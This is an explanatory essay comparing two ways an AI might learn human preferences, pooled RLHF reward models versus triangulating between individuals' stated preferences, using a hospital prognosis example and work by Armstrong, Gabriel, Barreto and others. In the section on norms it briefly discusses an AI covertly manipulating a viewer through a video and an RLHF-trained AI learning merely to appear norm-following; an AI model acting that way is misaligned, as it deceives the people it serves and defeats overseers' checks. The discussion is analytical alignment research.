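# Triangulating between individuals or generalising over people: how an AI should learn human preferences

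## The two approaches and the terms they need

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend, want and value. A large part of it is learning people's preferences, which means finding out which of several possible actions they would prefer a system to take. For language models, developers usually do this by showing people two replies to the same request, asking which is better, and training the model towards the sort of reply people choose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

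No developer can ask everyone about everything, and the people who do answer disagree. An AI that aims to respect human preferences therefore has to draw conclusions that go beyond the answers it has. It can *generalise over people* by treating the individuals who answered as samples from a population and fitting a model that predicts what people, or people of a given kind, prefer. Or it can *triangulate between people* by keeping the stated preferences of particular individuals separate and inferring an answer from where those individuals agree, disagree or have said nothing. Both names are plain descriptions, not terms coined by a particular author.

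### One prognosis, two procedures

Suppose a hospital gives its patients an AI assistant, and a seriously ill patient asks it how long she has to live. The assistant could give an honest answer that is either blunt or gentle. The blunt reply would put the median survival time for her condition in the first line. The gentle reply would begin with what treatment can still do, speak of a range, and hold back the median until she asks again.

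A developer who generalises over people collects many pairs of replies like these and asks several hundred people to choose between them. The developer then fits a model that predicts their choices and trains the assistant to give replies that the model scores highly. If most raters preferred gentle replies, the new patient gets a gentle answer, even though none of the data was about her. If the developer also recorded ages or diagnoses, the prediction can be narrower, such as what people over seventy prefer, but the developer is still assuming that she is probably like the others.

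Triangulation starts with fewer people but much more information about each. Ana, who has a business to wind up, wants the figure at once. Bashir wants the truth, but no figure in the first conversation, and he wants his daughter in the room when he hears it. Chloe says only that she would never forgive a false reassurance. The assistant keeps the three statements separate and compares them. All three rule out a comforting untruth, so the assistant does too. Ana and Bashir disagree about timing, and a compromise would suit neither. Their reasons suggest that the timing should depend on the patient, so the assistant asks her whether she wants numbers now, later or not at all. None of the three said what to tell a patient who is fifteen, so the assistant has no basis for inferring an answer and should go back and ask someone.

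Raters might also like an assistant that asks first, and a model of people in general would then select the same reply. The two approaches can therefore lead to the same answer for different reasons.

The word "triangulation" comes from surveying. To locate a distant church tower, a surveyor measures the direction to it from two places whose positions she already knows and draws both lines on a map. The tower stands where they cross. She must keep each reading attached to the spot where she took it, because an average of the two bearings wouldn't locate the tower. A third sighting serves as a check. Three lines seldom meet exactly, but a large gap between them suggests a mistake. The analogy with preferences is limited, because a tower has one position, whereas there may be no single right tone for a prognosis, and preferences can fail to meet simply because people want different things.

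### What counts as a preference

A *stated* preference is what a person says she would choose, such as Ana's request for the figure. A *revealed* preference is what her behaviour implies. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that revealed preferences appeal to economists and AI researchers because an observer can derive from a person's choices both what she prefers and how much. An *idealised* preference is the one she would have with better information and clearer thinking. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies that idea to humanity as a whole in his "coherent extrapolated volition", which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". *New paper on aligning AI with human values* describes it as perhaps the most popular account of what an AI should optimise.

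Preferences are only some of the things an AI might follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, works through six candidates and finds a fault in each:

- **Instructions.** The AI does what the user literally says, which is how King Midas came to turn everything he touched to gold.
- **Expressed intentions.** The AI does what the user meant. But people can intend foolish or harmful things, and a fast system will meet situations for which nobody has formed an intention.
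- **Revealed preferences.** These need only behaviour, but many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and rare situations such as emergencies hardly show up in it. People also choose things that harm them, want things at other people's expense, and scale down their wants to fit a hard life.
- **Informed preferences.** Gabriel's term for idealised ones. They remove errors of ignorance, though somebody has to decide on the correction, and a rational, well-informed person may still want to hurt herself or others.
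- **Interests.** The AI does what is objectively good for the person. That deals with self-harm but leaves open how to trade one person's interests against another's, and whose count.
- **Values.** The AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel favours this option, in the form of principles that can take in the others, and grants that it leaves two hard questions: which principles, and who selects them.

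These can all differ for one seriously ill patient. Her instruction is what she types, "just give me the number", but her intention may be to learn whether she will live to see her son married. She has opened the page of survival statistics three times and closed it at once, which reveals something closer to dread. If she knew how loosely a median applies to one patient, she might ask for a range. It may be in her interest to start palliative care early, and her society may hold that she has a right to the truth whether or not it does her good.

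Alignment researchers seldom make these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four much-cited papers, three of them on learning from human feedback, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing and annotated 94 by hand. Of these, 82% use preferences to represent values, and 9% treat principles as the basis. About 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 91% name no specific group whose values the AI should follow.

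The choice of starting papers tilts the sample towards preference learning, so the 82% is a better estimate for research that grew out of RLHF than for writing on AI ethics at large. The annotators also agreed less than the text of the review suggests. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen questions in their table average about 70%. The figure for preferences is one of the more reliable ones, with 85.5% agreement on the question behind it. Agreement on whether a paper defines value at all was 75%, but most of that would be expected by chance (kappa was 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce).

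Accounts differ even on which sort of preference RLHF uses. Smart and colleagues trace the method to the economists' theory of revealed preference, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class direct comparisons between options as stated preferences. "Stated" seems the better word, because a rater who clicks on the gentler reply is answering a question and usually bears none of the consequences.

Whatever its source, a preference usually covers fewer situations than an AI needs. Bashir compared two ways of hearing bad news about himself in a first conversation, but he said nothing about written reports or news of his daughter's health. His comparison is a *partial preference*, which ranks some options in some context and leaves other options and contexts open. The term comes from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, who built a theory of how to combine partial preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart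 Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes a partial preference as a simple statement that A is better than B, tied to a context. Most technical work assumes that preferences are complete. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes a person could face, including pairs she has never thought about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider completeness one of the faults of the standard approach, and point to alternatives that can leave options unranked, for instance by giving an outcome an interval instead of a single number.

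### Reward models, pooling and aggregation

RLHF turns comparisons into a score by way of a *reward model*: a model that developers train on human judgements to rate an AI's outputs, and whose ratings they then use to train the AI. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, set out the usual assumption behind it, the Bradley–Terry model. For a given request,

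P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score of a reply and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and the wider the gap, the closer the probability comes to certainty. Training adjusts r until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as they can.

The formula has no term for the person. *Pooling* means fitting one model to everyone's judgements without recording who made which. Barreto and colleagues point out that this assumes the chance of A beating B is the average of that chance across individuals. If Ana is certain to choose the blunt reply and Bashir is certain to refuse it, the average is one half, the same as for two people who have no preference. Barreto and colleagues compare pooling to assuming a single user whose preferences match the population's average, and they illustrate the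 problem with a population that splits 51% to 49%. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its support leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

A developer who records which person gave each answer has other options. *Partial pooling* estimates a person's preferences from a weighted mix of her own answers and the population's. Barreto and colleagues propose a related model that learns a common set of features that matter to people from all the raters, then uses a few of one user's answers to learn how much each feature matters to her.

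*Aggregation*, the wider term, covers any rule, such as voting, that turns several people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, places RLHF and its relatives within that theory because they compress human preferences into a single score that applies to everyone. A developer who pools has therefore aggregated, even if she never consciously chose a rule. Triangulation also requires aggregation when one output must serve several people. The assistant could ask its patient what she wanted, but a printed leaflet must have one tone for Ana, Bashir and Chloe, so somebody needs a rule for how many people have to prefer a gentle tone, and how strongly, before the leaflet is written that way.

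### Generalising over people and over situations

Barreto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalisation. *Intra-user generalisation* means predicting what the raters would prefer in new situations, while *inter-user generalisation* means predicting the preferences of people outside the group of raters.

The distinction has consequences for how to collect data. Suppose m raters answer n questions each. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far a model's error on the collected answers can stray from its error on the whole population, and for large m the bound shrinks roughly in line with

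√((W/n + B) / m).

W stands for how much the error varies within one person's answers, and B for how much the average error varies from person to person. Asking each rater more questions shrinks the W term but not the B term, so with a fixed panel some uncertainty remains however many questions its members answer, and only adding raters can reduce it. For a fixed budget of answers, the bound is lowest when each answer comes from a newly drawn rater. Triangulation instead asks a few people many questions. That would be a poor design for predicting strangers' answers, but the result does not count against it when the AI serves the same people who answered.

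A model trained on RLHF data usually has to generalise to new people and new issues at once. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models a preference dataset as a sample of individual–issue pairs, each recording one person's view on one issue, drawn from more people and issues than any dataset could cover.

Triangulation avoids much of the leap over people, because it does not presume that a new patient resembles the average of earlier ones. But it needs the leap over situations as much as any other method does. Ana spoke about cancer, so when she develops heart failure, the assistant has to judge whether her reason (the business) still applies before it can use her statement. The assistant also still relies to some extent on likeness between people whenever it applies a lesson from Ana and Bashir to another patient.

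A developer can generalise over people by fitting one model for everyone, as pooled RLHF does, or one model per kind of person. The latter is possible with what *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls "steerable pluralism", where users or developers can steer a model to represent particular attributes faithfully. If asked to answer for devout patients or for young ones, such a model would shift its tone to match.

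The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a model for each person, which is easy to confuse with a model for each kind of person. In a passage of his book that Gardels reproduces in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each individual would prefer, and says they could in principle hold billions of such models, one for everyone on Earth. He also remarks that an AI whose actions affected only Chinese people would reflect their "(supposed)" communitarian values, and one whose actions affected only Americans would reflect their supposed individualism. Because his scheme adds up individual utilities, any national pattern has to emerge from the individuals. A model of "the Chinese patient", by contrast, starts with the pattern and applies it to each patient. Russell's scheme is not quite triangulation either, since each of his models fully predicts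 a person's preferences, while triangulation works from the incomplete preferences that person has stated.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) complained in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* that alignment researchers tend to picture either a single user or all 7.8 billion humans, and to skip the groups in between. One of his examples is a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. A separate model for each kind of person would help the robot, since toddlers have a lot in common, but it would not settle whose wishes the robot should follow when this toddler and this grandparent want different things.

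## The case for learning from people in general

A hospital's AI assistant will talk to patients its developer has never met, about questions its developer never asked raters. A model of people's preferences in general can offer those patients a reasonable answer from the first message. Nobody has stated a preference about most situations, but people are similar enough that one person's answers are evidence of what another would prefer. Reward modelling is the usual way to generalise from the answers we have to new situations and new people.

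### How a reward model goes beyond its data

In RLHF, the reward model r is usually a language model that developers have modified to produce one number per reply instead of text. Written out in full, the Bradley–Terry formula that connects those numbers to raters' choices is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

The gap r(a) − r(b) is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks a over b. If three quarters of raters choose the gentle prognosis over the blunt one, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. The predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

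To fit r, the training program computes the probability that r assigns to the reply the rater picked in each recorded choice, then adjusts the model to raise it. The adjustment to the score gap is proportional to the probability r assigned to the other reply, so a choice that r considered 10% likely changes the gap eighteen times as much as one it considered 95% likely. The scores settle where the adjustments from raters who chose a and raters who chose b cancel out.

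In the last stage, the assistant writes replies to new requests, r scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving far from the original model, because r is least reliable on replies unlike any that the raters saw.

The formula lets r predict comparisons that nobody made. Suppose raters also prefer the blunt prognosis to an evasive reply by 3 to 1. The gaps between scores add, so the odds multiply, and the model predicts that raters would choose the gentle reply over the evasive one by 9 to 1. A hundred possible replies make 4,950 pairs but need only a hundred scores. Because r takes text as input, it can also score replies about a disease that does not appear in the data.

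The formula has no index for the person. This is a drawback where raters disagree, but it also means that every rater's answers contribute to the score of every reply any patient receives. If Ana had only her own reward model, it would have to score replies about heart failure from her answers on other subjects, because she has given none on that one.

Even a large collection of judgements may contain few on any one topic. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) sorted 18,319 comparisons by subject, and only 3.5% of them, about 640, concerned health. Few of those can have concerned a prognosis. A seriously ill patient isn't going to answer hundreds of questions before she can use the assistant, and she may need it most when she is least able to answer any. Learning from many people also reduces the effect of mistakes. A tired rater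 sometimes clicks on the wrong reply, and a model that has only her few answers can't correct for it. With many raters, such errors partly cancel, provided they don't all make the same one.

### Why one person's answers bear on another's

Using strangers' answers to learn a person's preferences makes sense only if people have a good deal in common. Armstrong, whose theory of partial preferences belongs to the other approach, has argued that they do. His argument starts from his own negative result that nobody can work out a person's preferences from her behaviour without further assumptions, even with a rule that favours simple explanations. For example, the patient who opens the page of survival statistics and closes it at once may want not to know, or she may want to know but lose her nerve, and nobody could tell which from her behaviour alone.

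Yet people infer one another's wishes all day long, and the person concerned often confirms that they got it right. Armstrong explains this with two faculties that he thinks evolution gave everyone in much the same form. An "empathy module" estimates what someone wants, and a prediction module turns that estimate into a forecast of what she will do. Write E for the estimate, and let a nurse and a doctor both observe a patient, K. Then

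E_nurse(K's behaviour) ≈ E_doctor(K's behaviour) ≈ E_K(K's behaviour and private thoughts).

The last term matters most. K knows her own deliberations, so if the outsiders' estimates come close to hers, they are also close to what she actually prefers. Armstrong concludes that the negative result and the everyday experience are both correct, because behaviour reveals preferences only when it is combined with assumptions that humans share. An AI that learned those assumptions from people in general could infer a new patient's preferences roughly as well as a nurse can.

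He says these faculties work only in typical situations, and would begin to fail for people who had altered their own minds, or for AIs. He also says they are similar but not identical from person to person. Americans, for example, tend to explain what someone does by her character, while Indians give more weight to her circumstances. Developers can easily overlook how much they rely on their own judgment. Armstrong gives the example of a programmer who builds a clickbait detector by collecting examples and adjusting the settings until the results look right. The programmer uses their own sense of what readers would regret clicking on, both to choose the examples and to judge the results. Armstrong accepts this as long as most people would judge alike, but he expects such a detector to generalise badly to new situations and sometimes to other people.

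The argument isn't enough to justify a pooled reward model. A nurse and a doctor can agree that Ana wants the figure now and that Bashir does not. They share a way of interpreting people, even though the people they interpret want opposite things. So the argument justifies using everyone's data to teach an AI how to interpret a person, but leaves open whether that data can substitute for the person's own wishes.

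Even that smaller conclusion counts against doing without general knowledge of people. To use Chloe's remark that she would never forgive a false reassurance, the assistant has to know what false reassurance is and why people resent it, and it can't have learned that from Chloe. In a follow-up post, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, Armstrong argues that even an AI that simply asks people what they want needs a human theory of mind to turn their answers into values. It also has to know when to ask. The question "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is worth asking if there is a cat between the machine and the wall, but is otherwise pointless.

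### Norms as an easier target than a person

In an online debate with Armstrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a different reason to aim at people in general. He imagined two instructions that Alice might give her assistant. The first is to help her as much as possible while taking great care to avoid anything she would find catastrophic, with doing nothing always acceptable. The second is to distil her preferences into a utility function and maximise it in every possible situation, however bizarre. Byrnes thinks that a competent assistant could follow the first instruction, but that the second is very hard to follow and goes badly wrong if Alice describes anything incorrectly.

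He then argued that an AI that watches enough YouTube videos could form a decent concept of behaviour that people would widely regard as uncontroversial. More complicated norms would require more videos, but the hard step, making the AI *want* to stay within the norms, would take the same effort. Capturing one person's preferences, with all their oddities and edge cases, would take much more of that effort.

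Armstrong replies in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* that ordinary-looking behaviour with ordinary results can still work by extraordinary means. An AI might make an explanatory video to persuade someone of something reasonable, and choose a colour scheme that happens to hypnotise that particular viewer. A person checking the video would see nothing odd. In the comments, Byrnes distinguishes two designs. In the first, people grade the AI's actions for being helpful and norm-following, and developers train it to earn high grades. In the second, which he had meant, the AI learns for itself what being helpful and norm-following is, and checks its plans against that concept using its full understanding of each plan, including any hypnosis. He grants that the first AI would probably learn to *appear* norm-following unless developers had other techniques, such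 as much better tools for inspecting its internals.

That concession applies to RLHF, which can fairly be described as training an AI to earn high grades from people. Byrnes's argument is a good reason to learn what people in general accept, but it does not support the standard way of doing so. His preferred design also assumes that developers can tie an AI's motivation to a concept it has learned, which is itself a research problem.

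Norms are most useful for ruling things out. In the hospital they would forbid lying about a prognosis, and the assistant could follow that rule without knowing anything about the patient. They wouldn't determine when to mention the median, since people regard either choice as reasonable. When Byrnes's AI finds no clearly acceptable action, it does nothing or asks its supervisor. Armstrong doubts that this can be enough for a powerful system, because some decisions leave the world in an unfamiliar state whichever option the system takes. On his view, the system must then weigh the good against the bad, which requires knowing both.

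### Learned models against hand-built ones

A general model can also learn more of what researchers would otherwise design by hand. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner makes this his main objection to Armstrong's scheme for combining partial preferences. He compares the scheme to early image recognition, where researchers designed features by hand and specified steps of reasoning that a human could follow. Much larger models with far more computing power and almost no hand-made features eventually did better. Steiner thinks value learning may develop the same way, and that Armstrong might do well to drop some of the scheme's details and let large models solve the problems they address.

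He is drawing on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps researchers in the short term, but that in the long run only methods that make use of growing computation matter. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the successes of these methods all took substantial human ingenuity too, and that Sutton had counted only some of the places where researchers needed it.

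Steiner's charge also fits only part of Armstrong's plan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the plan leaves most of the inference to the AI. People supply the assumptions and definitions, the method for learning preferences and the process for combining them. The charge is strongest against the combining process, because a person wrote its rules in advance.

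Steiner doesn't think prediction alone is enough either. He argues that human values belong to a particular level of description, and that an AI rewarded only for accurate forecasts will drift towards a lower level, such as biology. At present it makes little difference whether an AI understands "I want to stay healthy" as a wish about health or about the state of certain organs. Once medicine can replace those organs, the two interpretations will lead to different treatments.

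A commenter on Steiner's post suggested that this was the ordinary problem of generalisation, which machine learning will have to solve anyway. Steiner replied that "generalising well" covers several tasks. A model can predict more answers of the kind it trained on. It can extend a pattern to new cases, as when a system that has learned to write 0 to 20 in binary has to write 33. Or it can give better answers than the flawed human ones it learned from. Progress on the first task doesn't guarantee progress on the others. Testing a reward model only on held-back comparisons from the same raters measures only how well it does the first task, which is the easiest.

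The Bradley–Terry formula is also a human design, and that design leaves out the rater's identity. A large model could instead read everything Ana has said and learn for itself how to use it. Steiner's objection is therefore a reason against hand-written rules for combining preferences, but not a reason to discard the record of who said what.

### What raters' choices have in common

Whether people want similar things is partly an empirical question, and Vodrahalli and colleagues studied it for the judgements that developers use in RLHF. They began with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two language models. Removing ties, non-English conversations and conversations of more than one turn left 18,319 comparisons. For each one, they showed GPT-4o the request, both replies and the visitor's choice, and asked it to label the likely reasons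 for that choice. This produced 4,469 different labels, which GPT-4o then merged into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of comparisons, and these cover more than 89% of the original labels.

Most comparisons carry more than one label. These are the most common categories:

| Inferred reason | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% |
| Thoroughness | 39% |
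| Accuracy | 29% |
| Conciseness | 15% |
| Relevance | 15% |
| Engagement | 11% |
| Innovation | 5% |

To check the labels, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 comparisons. The participants saw which reply an earlier visitor had chosen and ticked the reasons that might explain the choice. They ticked the reason GPT-4o had generated for that comparison more than 70% of the time, far more often than a reason drawn at random from the whole collection. They ticked "other reasons" 8.35% of the time, and the researchers conclude from this that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. That estimate is generous because one of the options was always a reason written for that comparison. The result offers some support for Armstrong's idea that people interpret one another in similar ways, because the participants were explaining strangers' choices.

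The paper's summary goes further, saying the 21 categories capture more than 89% of preference variation "across individuals". The study did not measure that, because the 89% is a share of labels and no step of the analysis groups choices by the person who made them. The instructions to GPT-4o also asked for *stylistic* reasons, so a largely stylistic list is unsurprising. If a visitor chose a reply because it respected her religion, her choice could easily have ended up under "relevance".

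People can share a short list of reasons and still disagree widely. Thoroughness and conciseness are both near the top of the list, and they often conflict. GPT-4o phrased every label as a wish for more of some quality, so the list shows which qualities people judge replies by, but not where any one person stands on them. The researchers compare their categories to "eigenfaces", a small set of standard face images that is useful because faces differ and software can combine the images to reconstruct most of them.

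The priorities also change with the subject. People who ask about computing want accuracy and clarity and have almost no interest in humour, which matters much more in the arts. A single overall ranking of models hides similar differences. GPT-4 ranked first overall but third for conciseness, where GPT-3.5 ranked first, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked sixth overall but fourteenth for conciseness.

For a defender of general models, the study is most useful because developers could use its categories to train models and describe users. Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the comparisons with a given label, which significantly improved performance on that quality for nearly 40% of the categories. Training on "conciseness" cut the length of replies by 60%. They also suggest describing each user as a combination of the categories, which resembles the reward features of Barreto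 and colleagues. An assistant that had learned these dimensions from other people could place a new patient on them with a few questions. The study supports this claim better than the stronger claim that people want the same things.

### When a model learns the wrong feature

A model can predict people's choices accurately and still be mistaken about the reasons for them. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) notes that alignment methods tend to treat preferences as concrete expressions of values, an assumption that philosophers increasingly question. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A patient always picks doctors who take time to explain her options, and by coincidence they have all been family doctors. An assistant that understood her reason would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that had instead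 learned that she prefers family doctors would steer her away from specialists.

Their benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences and then removes them. The researchers took eleven "deep values", such as justice, fidelity and not harming others, from the philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They paired these with twenty "shallow preferences", such as formal or informal address, chosen with the help of human raters. They then show a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one invented user. She might always choose a legal assistant that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never changes its methods. The deep value and the shallow preference predict these choices equally well. For the test question, the researchers swap the shallow features, so that the assistant that avoids harm is now the rigid one, and ask the model which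 assistant she is more likely to choose. The score is the share of answers that follow the deep value.

Across nine models and 104,725 answers, the average score was 0.30, where random guessing would give 0.50. Individual models ranged from 0.23 to 0.40. Showing them more choices made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Reasoning step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because the models kept returning to the surface features. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33.

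A defender of general models can fairly reply that the benchmark is harsh. The user's choices fit both explanations equally well, so before the swap nothing in the data shows that the value is the right one to follow. Somebody might really care more about an adaptable assistant than about correcting old errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case and accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. When people checking the materials were told which value a user held, they predicted the matching choice 91% of the time, but the models had to infer the value, so that figure doesn't show how well people would do on the test itself. The results with the explicit instruction weaken the defence somewhat, because the models were told what to look for and their average was still well below one half.

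The test also involves a different kind of learning from RLHF, because in each trial a trained model must draw conclusions from one user's choices, whereas a reward model trains on the choices of thousands. If the coincidence is specific to one patient, other people's data will help expose it, because some of them will have liked specialists who explained things well. In that respect, the benchmark illustrates a danger of relying on one person's choices. But pooling can't remove a coincidence that exists across the whole population. For example, clear writing and correct medical advice often go together, and raters who can't check the advice will reward the writing. The nine models tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

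Developers can also ask better questions. The commenter who debated with Steiner proposed that a system should list every plausible generalisation of what people have told it, construct cases where these disagree, and ask people about them. The patient in the example would need to answer only one question, whether she would rather see a specialist who explains everything or a family doctor who is always in a hurry. Steiner doubted that people could give trustworthy answers about humanity's distant future, where they contradict themselves and have thought too little, but they are well able to choose a doctor.

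In another online exchange, Steiner welcomed the idea of learning from the text behind a decision as well as the decision itself. He suggested holding back all the decisions on one topic to test whether a model's conclusions carry over to it. The benchmark gives some reason to think that explanations would help. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told language models which values the options stood for, the models matched them accurately, so much of the difficulty seems to be inferring a reason from choices alone. A rater who prefers the gentle prognosis could explain that a median survival figure once misled her father, and a developer can pool such explanations as easily as the choices themselves.

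## The case for starting from particular people's stated preferences

Armstrong has drawn up the most detailed plan for building an AI's goals from a person's own limited comparisons. His research agenda starts from the partial preferences in one person's head at one moment and ends with a utility function for an AI to act on. He estimated a little over a 10% chance that this route could lead to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other methods. Triangulation between people, one of those methods, needs his account of what a person's statement is but has less use for the single utility function.

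### Preferences inside a person's model of a situation

Armstrong's agenda places partial preferences inside a person's own mental model of a situation. Each one compares two possibilities that differ in only one respect. Armstrong's examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of a mugging. The second preference depends on the person picturing the alley as a place where muggers wait.

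Armstrong uses people's mental models to get around his own result that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, since two people who behave identically can have different mental models. He acknowledges that calling the comparisons in these models "preferences" is a designer's choice that no fact about the world requires. Each comparison also has a weight, which is how strongly the person holds it relative to her others.

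A person has very few such comparisons in mind at any given moment. Asking her questions can elicit more, but a question can also create a new preference, and a questioner with a stake in the answer can steer it. Armstrong therefore limits the AI to "one-step hypotheticals", brief questions that change the person's state of mind only slightly. One example would be "Would you want your daughter there when you get the results?" A long story about a dying father would be ruled out because hearing it might change the answer. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may no longer fit together.

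A short question can take a long chain of reasoning to answer. Armstrong imagines the fire at Notre-Dame threatening a relic that some believe is part of the True Cross. Ten firefighters could go in and save it, with a 10% chance that all of them die. He considers the relic's history, the feelings of believers and of French people, the expected loss of one life, the risks that firefighters accept as professionals, and the years of life they would lose. He decides against the rescue, but says he would change his mind if the risk were lower.

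He would record the simple comparisons behind that verdict as partial preferences, rather than the verdict itself, along with his views on how to reason about them, such as his reminder to beware of status quo bias. Someone who thinks no object is worth a life reaches the same verdict from one comparison. An AI that stored only verdicts would treat the two people alike, and would serve one of them badly if the risk fell to one in a thousand.

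### From comparisons to a utility function

Under the agenda, the AI next groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to situations the person never considered. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft in every possible world, but would not cover music or friendship. The AI then weights the extended preferences and adds them up. Armstrong expects this step to settle most contradictions by compromise, because preferences are rarely opposed in every respect. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online gaming.

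One commenter doubted that partial preferences could be extended to all possible worlds. He valued the existence of positive conscious experiences, but he had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained any, so he couldn't say what his preference implied for every world. He also didn't see how standard machine learning could. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belonged to an earlier stage of the plan, in which the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to, and he agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. He added that it might be unnecessary to complete partial preferences before combining them. If so, a developer can leave them partial, as triangulation does.

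People also have preferences about their preferences. Someone may fear flying and wish she didn't, or want to be more generous than she is. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences, and in his scheme they raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. If a patient reads survival statistics every night and wishes she could stop, her wish reduces the weight of the urge to read them. A meta-preference doesn't automatically override other preferences, since a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour should not overrule a deep love for a particular person.

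Some meta-preferences concern the synthesis itself, such as a philosopher's possible wish for simple principles to count for more. Armstrong orders meta-preferences and lets each one affect only those below it, because they could otherwise reinforce themselves. The wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, so a rule that rewarded simplicity would strengthen the wish that produced the rule. He lists self-referential preferences among the problems his method leaves unsolved.

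Armstrong also treats preferences about one's own identity separately. For example, he wants to understand black holes himself, which is different from wanting somebody to understand them. Such preferences seem more fragile to him than preferences about the world, so he considers using a softened minimum instead of a sum to combine them. Under that rule, a large gain on one preference can't easily make up for the near-total loss of another.

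Armstrong knows that human preferences look nothing like a utility function, but he still aims for one. His reasons are that utility functions tend to survive when an agent can modify itself, and that developers can move them from one system or situation to another. Both reasons are about what suits a powerful AI, so they don't give a hospital assistant any reason to reduce what Ana or Bashir told it to a single scale.

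### Why adding up comparisons fails

Armstrong himself found a mistake in the weighting and adding step, and he illustrated it with five options, A to E. In a hospital version of his example, Bashir is considering how to receive test results. He prefers a visit (A) to a phone call (B) or a letter (C), and he prefers a phone call to a letter, an email (D) or a text message (E). Each comparison has a weight of 1.

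Armstrong's earlier method turned each comparison into a utility function that gives the better option +½, the worse option −½ and everything else 0. Adding the five functions produces the middle column below.

| Option | Adding the comparisons | Armstrong's repair |
|---|---|---|
| A: visit | 1 | ⅔ |
| B: phone call | 1 | 0 |
| C: letter | −1 | −⅔ |
| D: email | −½ | −1 |
| E: text message | −½ | −1 |

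The visit and the phone call tie, even though Bashir compared them directly and chose the visit. This is because the phone call was compared with more of the poor options. If he mentioned that he also preferred the phone call to a fax, it would overtake the visit. The gap between the visit and the letter is also wrong. It would be 1 without their direct comparison. Including that comparison doubles the gap to 2, although his preference for the visit already followed from the other comparisons.

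The repair treats each weight as a distance. A comparison with weight w is a request that the better option should score w more than the worse one, and the AI looks for the scores that come closest to meeting all the requests at once. When each comparison involves two options, it chooses U to minimise

Σ wᵢ · (wᵢ − (U(betterᵢ) − U(worseᵢ)))².

Armstrong calls this quantity the energy, and the comparisons behave like springs that resist being stretched or squeezed. Bashir's first three requests put a visit 1 above a phone call, the phone call 1 above a letter, and the visit only 1 above the letter, so they can't all be met. Minimising the energy puts the phone call halfway between the other two, ⅔ from each, so the visit is 4/3 above the letter. That is between the 2 implied by going through the phone call and the 1 that Bashir gave directly. The email and the text message are each 1 below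 the phone call. A fax would also be 1 below it, and adding one wouldn't raise the phone call.

This removes the error, but the new scores still contain rankings that Bashir never gave. He didn't compare a letter with an email, yet the letter now scores higher, only because he said that a visit beats a letter. Without that comparison, all three written options would score −1. The letter's higher score makes sense if he meant that the visit was better by exactly 1, but if he was only saying which he would rather have, it comes only from how the scores are calculated. Armstrong uses the weight both for how much better one option is and for how much the person cares about getting that ranking right, on the grounds that the two usually go together in humans.

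The gaps are larger when comparisons don't connect. Suppose Bashir had said only that a visit beats a letter and that a phone call beats an email. Nothing then links the two pairs to each other or to a text message. Armstrong fills the gap by giving every unconnected group the same average score. The visit and the phone call get ½, the letter and the email get −½, and the text message, which Bashir never mentioned, gets 0 and so ranks above a letter. That ranking comes from a convention for completing the function, but anyone who saw only the finished scores would take it for something Bashir wanted.

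### From one person to several

Armstrong deliberately leaves out how to combine different people's utility functions. He says one could put them on some half-plausible scale and add them, and he has suggested first removing any preference for other people to come to harm. Applying his method across people raises problems that don't arise within one person.

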